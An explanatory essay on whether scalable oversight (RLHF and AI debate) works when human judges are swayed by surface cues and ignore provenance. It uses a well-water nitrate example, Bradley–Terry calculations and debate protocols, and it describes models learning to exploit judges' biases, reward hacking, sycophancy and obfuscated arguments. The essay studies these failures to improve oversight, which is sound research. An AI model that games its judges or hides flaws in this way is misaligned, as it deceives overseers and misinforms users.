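# Can scalable oversight rely on human judges who ignore where claims come from?

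## What human judges do in AI training, and what provenance means

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let a weaker supervisor correctly judge the work of a more capable AI system. The supervisor is usually a person, and the work is usually an answer, an argument or a piece of code. These methods are needed because of how developers train chatbots and other language models. At several points in training, a person judges whether the model's output is good, and the developer then adjusts the model to produce more of what that person approved. This works as long as the person can tell good output from bad. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run.

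Definitions of scalable oversight differ slightly on what makes it difficult. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau et al., 2025) describes it as giving accurate feedback when human judges have limited skill and time. This second definition also applies when the model is not especially capable but the judge has, for example, only four minutes to check a chemistry answer and doesn't know chemistry.

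In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out that human judgements enter at every stage of training, from choosing data to auditing the finished system, and that researchers have hardly examined the psychology of those judgements. One of the bottlenecks they list is "expertise-limited verification", meaning that people can check only what they know enough to check. Readers who cannot check a claim directly can still ask where it comes from, but research on information literacy, the study of how people find and weigh information, raises the worry that many may not.

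### A question about well water

Suppose a test finds a high level of nitrate in a family's well water, and a parent asks a chatbot whether boiling will make the water safe for baby formula. The model drafts two answers. The plain one takes three sentences. It says no, because boiling drives off water and leaves the nitrate behind, which raises the concentration, and it tells the parent to use water from another source. The polished one runs to four paragraphs with headings. It says yes, explains confidently in chemical terms that boiling for ten minutes breaks nitrate down, and cites two web pages. One is a real World Health Organization page on boiling water, but it is about germs. The other is from a company that sells kettles, and it does say that boiling removes nitrate.

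The plain answer is correct. Nitrate is a dissolved salt, and boiling concentrates it.

A judge is the person whose verdict on an answer or argument serves as feedback for the system, though some methods give that role to another AI model. Here the judge is a paid rater with no training in chemistry and many other comparisons to get through. The polished answer makes a good first impression with its length, headings, fluent technical prose, tone of certainty and two citations. These are surface cues, features that can sway a verdict without bearing on truth. They are sometimes useful, since, as UK AISI notes, non-experts can judge how far to trust an expert's message from its tone, confidence or crispness. Whether the same cues are informative in a model's output depends on how they got there.

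### What happens to the verdict in RLHF

The best-known use of such verdicts is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people are predicted to prefer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard recipe, which starts with a model that can already follow instructions and then uses the judges' verdicts.

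Say the rater picks the polished answer. In the simplest version of the method, the only record of that decision is the question, the preferred answer and the rejected one. The record is the same whether the rater believed the chemistry, was impressed by the World Health Organization, or felt that four paragraphs looked more helpful than three sentences.

The developer gathers many such records, across many questions and raters, and uses them to fit a reward model. This is usually a copy of the language model, altered to take in text and output a single number, which is higher for the kind of text that raters preferred. The reward model's only information about nitrate comes from the language model it was copied from and the raters' choices. If raters tend to prefer answers with citations, whether or not the citations are valid, then a reward model that scores answers higher for having citations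 fits its data well.

In the last step, the language model generates several answers to each of a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person has to read any of these answers. The rater's decision about well water now slightly influences how the model writes about mortgages and Roman history. Lambert explains that ordinary fine-tuning gives the model a specific text to imitate, while RLHF works on whole responses and shows the model what a better response looks like. He reports that the lessons of RLHF carry over to new subjects far better. Mistaken lessons presumably carry over too. The textbook also calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective", one that a developer can optimize too much.

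RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. For problems with answers that a program can check, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers train on the result of the check, and no rater has to decide which answer is right. Lambert says preference training largely handles style, along with subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. But raters vote on whole answers, so if the well-water rater picks the one with the friendlier layout, that vote also favors the false claim in it.

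*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three models, extension, evidence and authority, and recommends that designers split a rating into separate dimensions and fit each to the model that suits it. In the example, a single click combines two judgments. The rater may have authority over which answer is more pleasant to read, since that depends on what people like, and nobody needs to check a source for it. But the click is at most evidence about what boiling does to nitrate, and that evidence is only as good as the rater's means of finding out.

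### What happens to it in debate

Debate changes what the judge sees. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell describe the procedure in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, and a human reads the transcript and decides which one gave the most true and useful information. That debater wins. Training rewards each debater for winning this zero-sum game, and there is a theoretical case for hoping that the best way to win is to tell the truth.

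In the well-water case, one copy of the model argues that boiling works and the other argues that it does not. The debater for boiling opens with the World Health Organization page. Its opponent replies that the page is about germs and asks for the line that mentions nitrate, but there isn't one. The opponent adds that nitrate stays in the pan when water boils away, just as the salt in sea water does. The rater knew nothing about nitrate but does know about salt, and can now decide correctly.

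The debater for boiling could instead answer that it has cited two published sources and its opponent none, and the rater could find that persuasive. Training would then strengthen the habit of citing loosely and weaken the habit of appealing to salt pans. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, use the term judge hacking for this kind of failure, in which a system learns to exploit its judge's biases and wins approval without being right.

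Many versions of debate are recursive. Buhl and colleagues describe how the debaters pick out the sub-claim they disagree on, argue about it, narrow it again, and bring in the judge only at the end. The judge might then see only the question of whether a particular web page mentions nitrate, and never the original question about baby formula. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, a model that simulates human judgement decides the debates, so human judgement reaches the trained system indirectly, much as it does through the reward model in RLHF.

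Experiments on debate often include a comparison condition called consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer and the judge questions it before deciding. The experimenters choose which answer the adviser argues for, and they often assign the wrong one half the time so that the judge cannot simply defer to the adviser.

### Three senses of provenance

Provenance means where a claim comes from. In the well-water example, that covers three things a judge might want to know.

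One part of provenance is authorship, which includes who makes or publishes the claim, what they know, and what they stand to gain. The World Health Organization has expertise in water safety and doesn't sell kettles, while the kettle company has an obvious interest in the answer. The plain answer has no named source.

One kind of provenance is evidence, meaning the measurement, document or calculation to which a reader can trace a claim. The World Health Organization page does not support the polished answer because it is about something else. The plain answer has better evidence than it seems to, since its claim rests on a fact about evaporation that anyone with a saucepan can confirm. Similarly, Irving and Askell say that a debate is useful only if the judge can check some facts, by recognising them as true or by looking them up. In their example, both debaters have seen a coin flip and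 the judge has not, so a debate about it would be useless because the judge cannot check anything.

Provenance also includes the process that produced the text and the pressures that shaped it. Both answers came from the same model, which was trained to win approval. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* makes the same point about debaters, whose training gives them no incentive to tell the truth beyond what the judge will accept. A person writing a leaflet usually cites a source because they consulted it, and they can lose their job for inventing one. Voudouris and colleagues observe that AI systems stand outside the social norms and institutions that make it tolerably safe to delegate to people. A model may cite a source because earlier raters liked citations. Knowing this doesn't help the rater choose between the two drafts, since it is equally true of both, but it does give the rater reason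 to put little weight on the headings and confident tone.

A judge who considers only authorship, only evidence or only process can still go wrong. A rater who looks only at authorship sees the World Health Organization's name, confirms that the link is genuine, and votes for the polished answer. A rater who looks only for evidence opens the kettle company's page, finds the sentence about nitrate, and votes the same way. A rater who thinks only about process distrusts both drafts and has no basis for choosing between them. To rule out both citations, a rater has to check authorship and evidence, and even then learns only that the polished answer lacks support, though it could still be true. To conclude that "boiling makes it worse", the rater needs either a better source or some thought about the claim itself.

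This is why neglecting provenance and reasoning poorly about content are separate faults. A rater who never opens a link but remembers that boiling salt water leaves the salt behind picks the right answer. Another rater opens both pages, reads on the World Health Organization's page that boiling makes water safe to drink, concludes that this must include water with nitrate in it, and picks the wrong answer. Teaching people to check who runs a website would not help the second rater much, but an opponent who says "that page is about germs" might. The two faults compound each other, though, because as the work under review moves further beyond what a judge can reason about unaided, the judge has to rely more on where the claims come from.

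### What the judge has to get right

Buhl and colleagues make "good human input" one of the key assumptions of their safety argument. Judges don't have to be right about everything, but their verdicts must reward correct answers reliably enough over the range of questions the method actually puts to them. Buhl and colleagues also distinguish random errors from systematic ones. If one rater mistakenly favours the polished answer and another the plain one, the errors should cancel out over the course of training. Systematic errors recur in the same direction. If most raters favour answers with citations, collecting ten times as many ratings only makes the reward model learn that bias more precisely.

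How often a judge may err also depends on which questions are counted. Irving's 2025 post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* considers the assumption that a judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of the questions drawn from some distribution μ, and asks what μ should be. It could be the questions people ordinarily meet, or the questions that come up once trained debaters have learned to play well, which may be very different. For example, a rater might judge 99 in 100 household questions correctly and err only when a reputable source turns out to be about a neighbouring topic. If debaters learned to steer every argument towards that situation, the rater would see only the kind of question they get wrong, and their accuracy on everyday questions would be little evidence that the method is safe.

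The question is whether judges who pay little attention to provenance err in a consistent direction on the verdicts that RLHF or debate depends on, and whether a system in training can find and use that bias. A finding that people rarely check sources would not settle this. Neither method, as its designers define it, includes a step in which the judge looks up who published a claim. Irving and Askell ask for checkable facts, which can include facts the judge recognises on sight. In the debate over well water, the opposing debater checked the sources, and the rater only had to follow the exchange. We therefore need to test whether the methods require judges who check sources. Irving and Askell made a similar point about judging in general in 2019, when they said that only experiments could show whether people are good enough at it, and under which rules of debate.

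## What biased labels do to a reward model

If most raters share the preference for headings and citations that led to the wrong answer being chosen in the well-water comparison, the effect on the trained model depends on how the developer converts raters' choices into scores. The standard method is based on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

### The Bradley–Terry model

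The Bradley–Terry model gives every answer a hidden strength. The chance that a judge prefers one answer to another is that answer's share of the two strengths added together, so an answer of strength 3 beats an answer of strength 1 three times in four. Developers usually write the strength as the exponential of a score r, which turns the formula into

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts a gap between scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Fitting a reward model means searching for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

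Lambert describes the choices in this model as a "noisy reflection" of the underlying strengths. Judges may pick the weaker answer, and do so more often when the two are close in strength, but nothing else affects how often they make this mistake. If strength means correctness, then under this model a rater is no more likely to be fooled by a polished wrong answer than by a clumsy one. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), in which people chose between short clips of an AI agent's behaviour, added a 10% chance that the person answers at random. That accounts for carelessness, but not for errors that consistently favour one kind of answer.

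### One pair of answers, judged many times

To put a direction in, let q stand for how correct an answer is, s for how polished it looks, and b for the weight a judge gives to polish. The judge then chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, but using the score

v = q + b·s

Suppose answer A is correct and plain (q = 1, s = 0), and answer B is wrong and polished (q = 0, s = 1.5). A judge with b = 0.8 scores A at 1 and B at 1.2, and so prefers the wrong answer about 55% of the time. A judge with b = 0 prefers the right answer about 73% of the time. The two answers score the same at b = 2/3, and judges with a higher b favor the wrong one.

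Carelessness doesn't change which answer a judge picks more often. An unbiased judge who answers at random one time in ten picks the right answer 71% of the time instead of 73%, and a majority of 101 such judges would almost never be wrong. If half the verdicts are random, the figure is still 62%, and the majority would seldom be wrong. Pooling the biased judges' verdicts makes errors more likely. One of these judges picks the wrong answer 55% of the time, a majority of 101 does so about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 almost always does. A reward model fitted to unlimited labels from them would score B, the wrong answer, exactly 0.2 above A. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) points out that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly and can get the size of the gaps wrong, but this one would get the ranking wrong.

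Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize a different systematic error, in which stressful working conditions shift what raters reward, but they have not measured this. They also point out that quality control based on agreement between raters does not remove a bias that raters share. If only one rater opened the kettle company's page and considered who wrote it, that rater would look unreliable for disagreeing with the others.

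Experiments confirm that reward models tolerate random errors well. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports training reward models on randomly corrupted labels and testing them on RewardBench, which measures whether a reward model ranks the better answer first. Accuracy was 0.804 with a quarter of the labels random, 0.757 with half random, and 0.532, close to chance, with all of them random. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used noise that reversed about a third of 300,000 labels, and extra labels still improved results along much the same curve. The errors in both cases had no common direction, so these results provide little evidence about judges who share a taste.

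For systematic errors there is a proof. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study the tendency of models to endorse what a user believes even when it is false. They assume unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to fit any scores. If raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the learned reward favours agreement, on average, exactly when the raters' average log-odds of choosing an agreeing answer over a correcting one are positive. (The log-odds are the score gap that the formula needs to explain how often one answer wins.)

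Because the learned bias depends on average log-odds, it can run against flattery even when raters usually prefer the flattering answer. Suppose raters choose that answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the falsehood is blatant. The flattering answer gets most of the votes, yet the average log-odds are slightly negative because the one strong rejection outweighs the nine mild preferences. A survey showing that polish usually sways raters therefore can't establish the sign of the learned bias without also measuring how decisively they reject the answers they recognize as false.

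### What happens when the reward model chooses

A 55% error rate on one awkward pair does not show that training goes wrong overall. The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the reward model has learned v perfectly, and that among the model's answers to a prompt both q and s follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let ρ be the correlation between them. The expected quality of the chosen answer is then

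E[max of n] · (1 + bρ) / √(1 + b² + 2bρ)

The first factor is the expected largest value among n independent draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.77 for n = 16. The fraction is the correlation between quality, q, and the judge's score, v. Its numerator is the covariance of q and v, and its denominator is the standard deviation of v. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers raises v by about 1.77 standard deviations on average, and raises quality in proportion to its correlation with v.

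| Weight on polish (b) | Correlation of polish with quality (ρ) | Expected quality of the best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | +1.77 |
| 0.8 | 0 | +1.38 |
| 0.8 | −0.6 | +1.11 |
| 2 | 0 | +0.79 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −0.22 |

The judge with b = 0.8, who preferred the wrong answer in the earlier example, is still a decent selector when polish and quality are unrelated, losing only about a fifth of the possible gain. The chosen answer is worse on average than one picked at random only when bρ falls below −1. At exactly −1, the judge's score carries no information about quality. Below −1, choosing from more answers lowers the expected quality further. With b = 2 and ρ = −0.6, the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers has an expected quality of about −0.40.

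Crossing the threshold requires a sufficiently negative ρ. Since ρ cannot be lower than −1, it also requires b to be greater than 1, which means the judge gives more weight to polish than to correctness. With b = 0.8, even the least favourable correlation leaves a gain of about +1.06. But b depends on the question as well as the person. A rater who knows that salt stays in the pan gives correctness real weight in the well-water case. When asked about drug interactions, the same rater may have almost nothing to go on except polish, so b, the ratio of the two weights, becomes very large.

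The correlation also has to be negative among answers to the same question, since those are the answers that compete. It may well be positive for easy questions, where a model that knows the answer also writes it fluently. Limited effort could make polish and truth trade off. For example, a model with a 300-word limit can use those words for reassurance or for the exception that matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses the extreme case, in which a system with limited resources optimises a measure that leaves out some of what people care about. If the optimisation converges, it drives everything left out to its minimum. This result would apply in full only if the judge could not see correctness at all, whereas here v still includes q.

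The other likely case is questions that are too hard for the model. On these, an honest draft says that the evidence is unclear or that the model does not know, and a fluent, specific, confident draft is probably invented. Judges also tend to have little expertise on these questions, which would lower ρ and raise b at the same time. This is a plausible guess about where the threshold lies, and measuring it would require knowing the right answers to such questions.

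Shapira and colleagues measured, for each question, whether selecting answers by reward favored sycophancy. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, then generated 64 answers endorsing the belief and 64 correcting it for each prompt. Public reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As n grew, best-of-n selection increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest. An average over all prompts would have hidden the increase.

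The normal distribution is an optimistic assumption. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the goal plus an error, and finds only weak effects when the errors are normal. But if extreme errors are much more common than extreme quality, the measure and the goal can become negatively correlated among the top scorers. A few answers with an extremely persuasive feature would be enough to cause problems that the table does not show.

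### Overoptimisation

Researchers had seen learned rewards fail under optimisation well before they analysed biased judges. The classic measurements are in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels were too expensive, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth, used that model to label pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then optimised against the smaller models, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. The true score rose at first and then fell while the smaller models' scores kept rising, a pattern called overoptimisation.

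Gao and colleagues fitted the curves as functions of d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence measures how far the optimised model's outputs have moved from the original's. For best-of-n sampling, the true score follows d(α − βd), which peaks at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, it follows d(α − β log d). Larger reward models and more data gave better true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

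The calculation in the table cannot produce a curve of this shape, because for fixed b and ρ, expected quality either keeps rising with n or keeps falling. Gao and colleagues likewise conclude that with independent, normally distributed error, the true score should lag behind the measured one but never turn down. They attribute the downturn mainly to answers unlike any the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, for example, a reward model may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps.

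*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later reported the same pattern in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes it in methods with and without a separate reward model, and in best-of-n sampling. Aouad and colleagues studied how the pattern depends on the amount of data, a gap in the original work. Across 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Under their theory, a developer can optimise more as the data grows, but only in proportion to that logarithm.

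It is easy to overstate how much of this bears on biased judges. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates three quantities: whether an answer is correct, how a human rates it, and how a reward model fitted to such ratings scores it. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues both measured the gap between the last two, using a large model in place of the human. More data narrows that gap, but closing it would give a developer a reward model that reproduces the judge's ratings, bias included. The gap that b describes is between correctness and the human's rating. Gao and colleagues list it as the main thing their set-up leaves out, and mention labellers who choose what only appears to match their intent.

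Evidence on the other gap has to come from tasks with known answers. Wen and colleagues found that RLHF made wrong answers more convincing to human evaluators. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) saw reward rise while accuracy fell in training against a weaker AI judge.

### Biases measured in reward models

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that surface cues predict which answer was chosen in one public preference dataset. The most detailed recent measurements are in *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), which tested five reward models, four of them at or near the state of the art.

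The test for length bias used school mathematics problems and compared an incorrect answer with two correct ones, a concise version averaging 171 words and a padded version of 477 words. Length had some effect on all five reward models. The oldest favoured padding, but several newer ones were less likely to pick the correct answer when it was padded, apparently because their developers had curated the training data to remove a bias toward long answers.

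To test how confidence affects scores, Fein and colleagues put a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" in front of an answer. When they hedged the correct answer, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, every reward model tended to score the unhedged one higher, which is backwards if the aim is to reward candour about uncertainty.

The flattery test used only questions that the reward model answered correctly when no user opinion was present, then added a user's wrong suggestion. The reward models then gave the user's mistake the top score 24% to 63% of the time. They had the information needed to rank the answers, but a sentence of opinion overrode it in these cases.

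These figures measure bias in reward models, not in human raters. Fein and colleagues did not trace how much of each bias came from the labels and how much from the underlying language model, and the reversed length bias is probably a result of developers' corrections. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) reports a flattery bias in a reward model trained on an AI judge's preferences, even though the judge's written principles discouraged flattery. There is also evidence of flattery bias in human raters. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of human preference data by Sharma and colleagues, which found that raters were more likely to choose answers that matched the user's beliefs, with truthfulness held constant. For length and hedging, the measurements show that biased scores persist in good reward models, but not where the bias comes from.

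### Subtracting a known bias

A developer who knows about a bias can try to remove it. Anyone who knows b and can measure s can recover q by computing v − b·s. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) takes this approach to five features of style, including answer length and the number of paragraph breaks, and statistical control for style in public votes on chatbots uses a similar idea. Fein and colleagues instead removed directions from the reward model's internal activations. This reduced the biases towards length, confidence and answer position, and average accuracy on a general benchmark fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3% at worst.

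A developer who has only labels does not know b. They can estimate how steeply the judge's score rises with polish, but in the model above that slope is b + ρ, which combines the judge's taste for polish with any real link between polish and quality. Subtracting the whole slope leaves q − ρs, which penalises polish if good answers tend to be polished. With b = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, this correction slightly lowers the expected quality of the best of 16, from +1.58 to +1.53. In the harmful case, with b = 2 and ρ = −0.6, it raises expected quality from −0.22 to +1.41. There is therefore a strong case for subtraction wherever someone can measure the cue, since it reduces quality only a little when the bias is mild and improves it greatly when the bias is severe.

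Some cues, such as flattery, are hard to measure. Fein and colleagues tried to remove flattery with the method that had worked for length, but they could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with correct ones or making some other sacrifice. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy, but applying it requires a detector for answers that endorse the user's belief. They note that any practical detector is noisy, and that a model trained against it may learn to exploit its errors.

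Correcting a bias toward one cue can also shift the bias to another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with increasing penalties on length. Its average answer shrank as intended, from 204 to 170 tokens (words or pieces of words), but its stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Training without the penalty had changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was the cause. The size of the effect may not carry over beyond this one small model and blunt penalty. More generally, none of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere. They prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can supply that evidence. A developer has to examine what the model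 writes after training on the corrected reward, and track both the corrected cue and the others.

Such tracking covers only the cues that somebody thought to list, and neglect of provenance is hard to list as a cue. A program can count the citations in the polished well-water answer, but if the developer subtracts credit for citations, an answer that cites a relevant page from a health authority loses as much as one that cites a kettle company. Citations that only appeared to support the answer misled the rater, and to detect those, someone has to open the page and see whether it backs the claim. A developer could pay careful checkers to do this for a sample of answers and estimate b from the difference between their verdicts and those of ordinary raters. The estimate would hold for answers like those in the sample, but training changes what the answers are like.

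## What the theory of debate asks of its judge

In a debate, an opponent checks the cited page and wins by finding something wrong with it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* and based it on one claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, the judge only needs to recognise a flaw once somebody has pointed it out, and doesn't need to know who the debaters are, what they want, or much about the subject.

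"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two debaters, Alice and Bob, answering a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the judge leans back towards Alice, until Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge could have felt certain after any of these turns and been wrong, so the debate ends only when one debater sees no reply that would change the judge's mind and resigns. The judge hears only one path through all the possible arguments, which here leaves out the beaches and the hotel prices. That path is good evidence only if both debaters chose their best reply at every turn.

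The rules also require judges to do some things that don't come naturally. A debater loses if even one of their points is refuted. Irving and colleagues worry that if Bob makes one moving point and one weak one, and Alice shows that the weak one is misleading, the judge may still side with Bob because of the moving one. They also want judges to reward a debater who successfully argues that nobody can settle the question, because otherwise hard questions would produce confident wrong answers. They regard debate's central claim as empirical, and the tests on people that Carro and colleagues review have given mixed results.

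### How a debate narrows to one step

The formal argument replaces the person with a program, H, which reads a statement and outputs true or false in polynomial time. That means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the statement's length. On its own, H can decide the problems that computer scientists call P. If an AI system proposes an answer x and H only has to check it, the range widens to NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. Irving and colleagues place ordinary reinforcement learning here, since the judge must be able to check the finished answer. Adding an opponent widens the range again. For a question q, Alice now wins if

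there is an x such that, for every reply y, H(q, x, y) = true

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play decides every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it would need exponential time.

Irving and colleagues show how this works by counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to split her total, and says there are four below 8, which is right, and three from 8 to 15, which is one too many. Bob picks the upper half. She says there is one from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob picks 12 to 15. She says there is one in the pair 12 and 13 and one in the pair 14 and 15. Bob picks the last pair, Alice has to name a prime in it, and she names 15, which the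 judge divides by three. A wrong total always leaves at least one wrong half for Bob to pick, so the judge only has to check the additions and test one number. Sixteen numbers take four halvings, and 2^100 numbers, more than anyone could count, take only a hundred.

Irving and colleagues' proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake on a simple check, such as whether 15 is prime. They describe their complexity results only as analogies.

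### When the last step is a fact

A judge can check that fifteen is divisible by three without considering who said it, but many real disputes end on something a judge cannot work out by reasoning alone. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that writes a large change to a program while a second model reviews it. The reviewer says that a particular function returns the wrong value. The coder traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, a call to a software library. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the live system runs a different version from the one documented. The judge can now look up the version number and decide without understanding the rest of the code.

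The coder's citation was genuine but irrelevant, like the World Health Organization page about germs in the well-water case, and the reviewer had a reason to notice. An opponent can do much of the source checking that a careful reader would do, even for a judge who would never have opened the link.

The judge must still be able to rely on whatever the debaters show. Irving and colleagues say that when debaters quote from material too large for the judge to read, debate works only if the quoted part "cannot be a lie". Their one experiment met this condition. Two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, taking turns revealing single pixels, which they could not forge, to a machine judge that could not see the rest. The judge identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels, and the honest side won on 88.9% of images when the six pixels were chosen in debate. A developer's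 software could likewise guarantee that a quoted sentence appears on a web page, but the sentence could still be false, like the claim on the kettle company's page that boiling removes nitrate.

In that case the judge can reason from what happens to salt. But suppose the debate is about how much nitrate this particular well contains, and each debater produces a genuine laboratory report with a different figure. Reasoning about evaporation won't help. More turns would bring more claims of the same kind, such as that one laboratory has lost its accreditation or that the other took its sample after heavy rain. The judge has to decide which source to believe. The opponent makes this easier by presenting the relevant facts, but the judge still has to weigh them correctly.

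The formal models send such questions to an oracle, which answers each query in one step, and no part of the model examines how. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) list human judgement, search results and sensor readings among the things an oracle can stand for. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out that analyses of debate treat the human's judgements as defining what is correct. The theorems therefore guarantee only agreement with the oracle. If the oracle is a person who believes the kettle company, or a search engine that repeats the company's claim, the debater who argues for boiling counts as the honest one.

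### Flaws that neither side can find

Even with a perfect oracle, the opponent may be unable to find the flaw in a false argument. Suppose Alice offers a hundred-step chemical argument that boiling removes nitrate. Bob knows that the conclusion is false, so at least one step must be wrong, but finding it would take more computation than either debater has. If only one step is wrong and he challenges a step at random, he has a one in a hundred chance of picking it. If he picks a sound step instead, the judge awards the debate to Alice. This is called an obfuscated argument. Beth Barnes reported the problem in 2020, after it appeared in early experiments with people.

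The 2018 proof did not reveal the problem because it assumed an honest debater who could carry out an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, but debaters must write out the complete argument in a form a human could judge. In the software example, they would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

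Prover–estimator debate still narrows to one subclaim at a time, but Bob no longer has to locate an error. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability. Alice then picks one of his probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. In the nitrate argument, Bob could give each of the hundred steps a 99% chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them hold is only 37%, so the conclusion fails. Alice could rescue it by showing that 99% is badly wrong for some step, but she doesn't know where the flaw is either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob does not need much more computation than Alice to find probabilities that she cannot tell from the truth.

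Some correct arguments fail this test too. If Bob gave each of the hundred steps 99.9%, the chance that all of them hold would rise from 37% to 90%. The verdict would then depend on a difference that hardly anyone could judge, so the protocol rejects such arguments even when they are true. An honest Alice has to find at least one stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of its subclaims change slightly. In software, she might supply many tests that together make it likely the code works, even though none is decisive. If she has a stable argument made of solvable parts, she can always win. Bob can win on average against a dishonest prover whether or not the argument is stable. These guarantees come from a version revised in July 2026, which corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The preprint's definition of stability used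 conditional probabilities of the subclaims where it needed marginal ones.

Under the older rules, a long and technical argument won by default if nobody could find the mistake in it. The newer protocol removes this advantage of polished answers by counting each additional doubtful step against the debater who relies on it.

### How little the judge has to read

A judge with a few minutes per verdict also needs a method that takes little time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's work as debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly. In its method, cross-examination, Alice writes down the result of every elementary step, or gate, in a computation. Bob either accepts the whole record or names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs, and the judge checks only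 that gate.

For a computation with s gates, the judge needs at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. With about a million gates, that is 23 bits, of which 20 identify the gate Bob disputes and three give the gate's output and its two inputs. A computation a thousand times larger needs only ten more bits. The general theorem covers every problem that debate can decide efficiently, and the number of bits for these problems grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. This class of problems is called PSPACE/poly (PSPACE plus a short hint that depends only on the length of the question).

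This result concerns how much the judge reads. It assumes all-powerful debaters and a judge who reads each bit correctly, knows what the gate should do, and can consult the input data directly. In the well-water case, the laboratory's nitrate figure would be part of that input, which the model takes as given. The judge reads so few bits that misreading one can reverse the verdict. If a judge gets one in ten disputed steps wrong, about one debate in ten goes the wrong way, however few bits the judge reads. The rate would be higher if a dishonest Bob could predict which sound steps the judge would mistake for errors.

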